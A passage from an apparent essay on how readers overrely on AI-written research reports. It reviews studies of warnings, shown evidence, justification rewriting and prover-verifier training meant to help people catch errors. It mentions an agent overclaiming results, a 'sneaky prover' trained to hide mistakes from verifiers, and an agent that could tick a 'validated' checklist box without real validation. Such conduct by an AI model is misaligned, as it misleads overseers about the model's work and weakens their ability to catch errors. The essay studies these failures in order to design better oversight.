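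The worst combination may be a clear headline claim and a confusing body. In the tabular paper, the agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and claimed as a main contribution that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He could see the gap because he knew the subject and read to the end. Someone who gave up after the introduction would have come away with the one claim that was easy to understand, which the experiments did not support.

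## Changes to the report and the review that reduce overreliance

Remedies for overreliance are meant for readers with less knowledge or time than Nguyen had when he reviewed the tabular paper. Some are applied before the reader sees the AI's answer, some change what appears beside it, and others change how the model learns to write. Any of them can seem to work just by making readers suspicious of everything, so the test is again whether the gap between the two acceptance rates (t − f) widens.

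### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right for 75 per cent of the meals. Three versions of the task tested ways to force people to think. People either answered alone and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Two simpler versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

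| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Versions that force thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People followed fewer wrong suggestions in the versions that forced thought, but their overall score hardly changed, apparently because they also followed fewer right ones. Judging from the averages, if a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people followed right suggestions about 72 per cent of the time in the simpler versions and about 67 per cent in the versions that forced thought. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong suggestions therefore widened from roughly 8 to 19 points. But right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the small loss on them cancelled most of the gain on wrong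 ones. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, and the drop from 72 to 67 could be chance. Even in the versions that forced thought, people did much worse on the misleading meals than those who had no AI.

The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that answering first works best. Participants also filled in a short questionnaire on how much they enjoy effortful thinking. In the half that scored higher, the share of wrong suggestions they followed fell from 77 to 57 per cent. In the other half it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be chance. The higher-scoring half also trusted the forcing versions less and was less keen to use them again. Researchers probably resemble that half, so they may benefit more from such a design than other people do, but also like it less.

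People who answer first may also stick to their answer. In the staged puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 42 per cent lower odds of switching to an AI answer that contradicted it. Sticking to a first answer helps a specialist with a good hunch, but not a reader who has no opinion about head 9.9.

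Forming an independent opinion about a circuit could take days. A reviewer could instead read only the claim and the plan, write down what the ablation should do if the claim is true, and then open the results. This might take a few minutes per claim, and a reviewer who cannot make the prediction learns that they do not yet understand the claim. Nobody seems to have tested this on research reports.

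### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

Answering a question first does not stop people from taking bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 online workers answer every question alone before showing them advice from GPT-4o. Each person answered two LSAT questions, for which the advice was wrong half the time, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars.

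One group saw plain advice. A second saw the advice with a fixed reminder that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with words highlighted if the model had assigned them a low probability. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

The rates below cover LSAT questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

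| | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three changes reduced the share of wrong advice that people took, but highlighting and withholding the answer also seem to have made people take less of the right advice. If highlighting had the same effect on 100 mechanism claims, of which 20 were wrong, readers would accept about four fewer wrong claims and 11 fewer right ones.

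Bo and colleagues judged each change by the ratio of the first rate to the second. Only the reminder improved it significantly (from 1.17 to 1.62, p = 0.04), and with 12 comparisons that result may be due to chance. On the jars, no change improved the ratio. People who had to finish the calculation themselves mostly just used the advice less. They moved towards good advice in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for plain advice, and towards bad advice in 57 per cent, compared with 85.

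The reminder added hardly any time, while withholding the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice for the jars. Neither more time nor more confidence meant better judgement. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong decision about the advice than after they made the right one.

In Skitka's study, putting the word "Verify" beside every cockpit instruction had no detectable effect, so relying on a reminder would be risky. Bo and colleagues expect their reminder to wear off as users learn to ignore it, and each of their participants saw it only four times.

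### Showing the evidence or explaining it

Readers who get only a reminder still have to find the evidence themselves. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national research agency, compared three ways of helping people find it. They asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30 per cent of these details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant, and a third had a language model's explanation.

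| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer (correct verdicts only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them, assuming exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. They agree with the researchers' direct test, in which the explanation group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Overall accuracy hid the explanation group's poor performance on wrong answers because the group did well on right answers, which made up most of the total.

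At these rates, checking 100 answers would take about 76 minutes with the full article, 55 with the paragraphs and 42 with the explanation. Someone who chose the explanation over the paragraphs would save 13 minutes and accept about ten more right answers, but also about 12 more wrong ones. People given the paragraphs seem to have rejected some right answers because the evidence they needed was missing. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, people with the full text were the most accurate, though their lead over the paragraph group could be due to chance.

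Part of the harm from the explanations probably came from how the researchers presented them. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prompted that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against it. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a defence of the answer as an independent check. The same confusion could arise in a laboratory if a second agent is asked to explain the evidence for a report's conclusion rather than to search the logs for contradictions, as an audit assistant might.

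For an interpretability report, the equivalent of the three paragraphs would be the lines of code and log that produced a number, placed beside the claim. Those lines might be enough to check the number, but a reader would often need the rest of the files to check that the number supports the claimed mechanism.

### Measuring whether a justification helps

When a report includes an explanation, its wording can vary, and some versions may help readers more than others. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of this that they call error verifiability. A rater first judges an answer without its justification and then judges it with the justification. The first judgement sorts the answers into four groups: right answers the rater accepted, right answers they rejected, wrong answers they accepted and wrong answers they rejected. The score is the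 average, over the four groups, of the share of correct verdicts once the rater has the justification:

v_bal = (v_right, accepted + v_right, rejected + v_wrong, accepted + v_wrong, rejected) / 4

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a rater accepts every answer, 90 per cent of the rater's verdicts are correct. But the rater scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, so v_bal is 0.5, the same as for guessing. A justification that only persuades the rater to accept answers therefore doesn't raise v_bal above the level of guessing.

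The researchers used three small commercial language models as raters and rewrote justifications in several ways without changing the answer. The table gives the range of changes in v_bal across three models whose justifications they rewrote. The starting scores were between 0.63 and 0.78.

| Way of rewriting | School maths | Competition maths | General knowledge | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
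| Numbered steps, formal or simpler style | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Flag differences from the model's other attempts | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Flag claims that a stronger model disputes | – | – | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

A cleaner style made school maths answers harder to judge for every model. Making only the least confident answers sound unsure usually raised the score by less than 0.02 and did no better than making every answer sound unsure, because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong. The methods that worked added information from outside the original justification. In maths, a second attempt that reaches a different result suggests an error. On factual questions, several attempts can repeat the same false claim, so the rater needs an outside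 fact-checker.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the training that makes models more accurate does not make their errors easier to see. For one open model, raters who saw justifications from an intermediate version corrected 71.7 per cent of the wrong maths answers they had previously accepted. With justifications from a version trained further on preferences between answers, the figure was 60.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that preference training makes the justifications of wrong answers more convincing, much as Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators.

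The gains from rewriting were measured with AI raters. In the only human test, 19 undergraduates judged 40 competition problems. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw the answer alone and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the original justification. Their agreement with the AI raters was moderate (a kappa of about 0.5), so the table is only a guide to what might help people.

An interpretability agent could use the same idea by running its analysis several times under different defensible settings and listing where the explanations diverge. Mahale's results on the Mary-and-John task suggest that the explanations would often diverge. The extra runs would take more computing time, but they would give the reviewer a short list of disagreements to read. Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence, since an agent that has memorized a published circuit may give the same answer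 every time.

### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A larger model, the prover, earns a reward for solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, rates as convincing. The solutions must be correct when the prover plays a helpful role and wrong when it plays a sneaky one. The verifier then learns to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, and the cycle repeats.

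The aim is for the verifier to accept every right solution (completeness) and reject every wrong one, however cleverly a prover argues for it (soundness). In practice the models only come closer to this. As training went on, human judges with limited time became more accurate at judging solutions from the helpful prover, which was trying to be right, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produced a model that was better at hiding mistakes, so anyone who uses the method needs to know which prover wrote a solution.

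The helpful prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. One learns to solve problems, and the other, the translator, keeps the answer the same but rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 per cent. Kim and Lee's version of the original method reached only 22.3 per cent.

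Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the original method may have scored badly in part because the prover could not reason before writing its proof. Still, a separate translator suits research reports, since one agent could run the experiments and another could write them up for checking. The translator is meant to preserve the solver's answer, so it would repeat a wrong finding.

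This kind of training needs problems with known answers. For circuits, that probably means constructed networks like the 84 used by Khan and colleagues, and a writing style learned on those may not suit reports on natural models. The training takes none of the reviewers' time, but developers rarely seem to aim for legibility. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), how easily weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning is now largely a by-product of other training goals, such as keeping the reasoning short.

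### One finding written in two ways

The following example is invented, including the model, the head and all the numbers. An agent has studied sentences like the one about Mary and John and reports this:

> Head 8.3 copies the name of the person receiving the gift to the end of the sentence. Ablating the head reduced the model's preference for the right name by 42 per cent, which confirms its central causal role. Activation patching showed that the head carries the identity of the name. These results establish that head 8.3 copies names.

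The same agent could have described the same work like this:

> Head 8.3 may copy a name to the end of the sentence. We tested 40 prompts of one form, in which the receiver's name always came first. Ablating the head lowered the margin for the right name from 3.8 to 2.2 (42 per cent). Ablating 20 randomly chosen heads from the same layers, one at a time, lowered it by 15 per cent on average, and by more than 42 per cent for two of the heads. In three runs, we patched in the head's output from sentences with other names. Two runs had no clear effect. The third, which used only short names, made the new name more likely in 29 of 40 prompts. The strongest evidence against the claim is that ablating the head made the right name more likely in 13 of 20 prompts in which the giver's name came first.

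The last result suggests that the head copies whichever name comes first. In the original 40 prompts, the first name was always the right one, so the head seemed to identify the receiver. With the order reversed, it pushed the model towards the wrong name, and removing it helped.

| Added line | Reader's decision without it | Reader's decision with it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts of one form | Cite the claim for all sentences about gifts | Limit it to this form or try others first |
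| Random heads | Build the circuit around head 8.3 | Look first at the two heads with larger effects |
| Failed patching runs | Accept that the head carries the name's identity | Leave this out until a rerun with all names |
| Reversed order | Accept that the head finds the receiver | Reject this and test whether it copies the first name |

The extra lines also change whether a check seems worthwhile. In the earlier example, a one-hour check found 80 per cent of errors and a wrong claim wasted ten hours. A reader of the first version might put the chance of error at 10 per cent. They would then skip the check, because it would save only 0.8 hours on average. A reader of the second version who puts the chance at 50 per cent would expect the check to save four hours.

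If the claim were true, the same lines in the second version could report that random heads had almost no effect and that the result held with the names reversed, which would also give readers more reason to accept it. Two-sided explanations seem to have worked in much the same way in the exam study. Replacing "confirms" with "suggests" in the first version would do much less, because it would weaken true and false claims equally. No one seems to have tested the second version's format on readers.

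The second version is about 85 words longer, or roughly 20 seconds of reading. For a report with 40 claims, that adds about a quarter of an hour. Most of the extra work falls on the agent, which must run the random ablations and the reversed prompts. The format also needs a length limit, since the agent-written personas paper buried its findings under caveats.

### Checklists that reassure without informing

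If a laboratory required these four lines in every report, an agent could fill them in as easily as it can write a confident sentence. For example, the agent whose validation code only looked up components on a list could have ticked a box marked "validated", and the tick might have made a reader trust the report more.

No study seems to have tested this risk directly, but some of the evidence above points to it. Participants in the study by Irons and colleagues trusted the AI explanations no more than the article or the paragraphs, but they put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who had the full article). A completed checklist could similarly raise trust in the findings even if nobody thought highly of the checklist itself. Checklists can also fail with AI reviewers, since Alharbi's models missed most of the inserted errors even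 when told to verify.

A required line is harder to fake if the writer must give a result that can count against the claim. An entry such as "random heads: 15 per cent on average, two of 20 above 42" can change a reader's mind, while "random baseline: done" gives them almost no information. Software could count the runs from the logs, so that the number of failed attempts doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to mention. Each figure could also link to the file that contains it.

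Reviewers would still have to open some of the links. Suppose a report has 40 claims with four lines each, and 10 per cent of the 160 lines do not match the files. A reviewer who opens ten lines at random and recognises every mismatch has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At five minutes per line, this takes 50 minutes, less than half the average time the human judges in Bai and colleagues' study spent on an output. A single mismatch would be a good reason to check the rest. This check would not catch a line that matches the files but describes a poor test, such as a random baseline drawn from heads that the model needs for every task.
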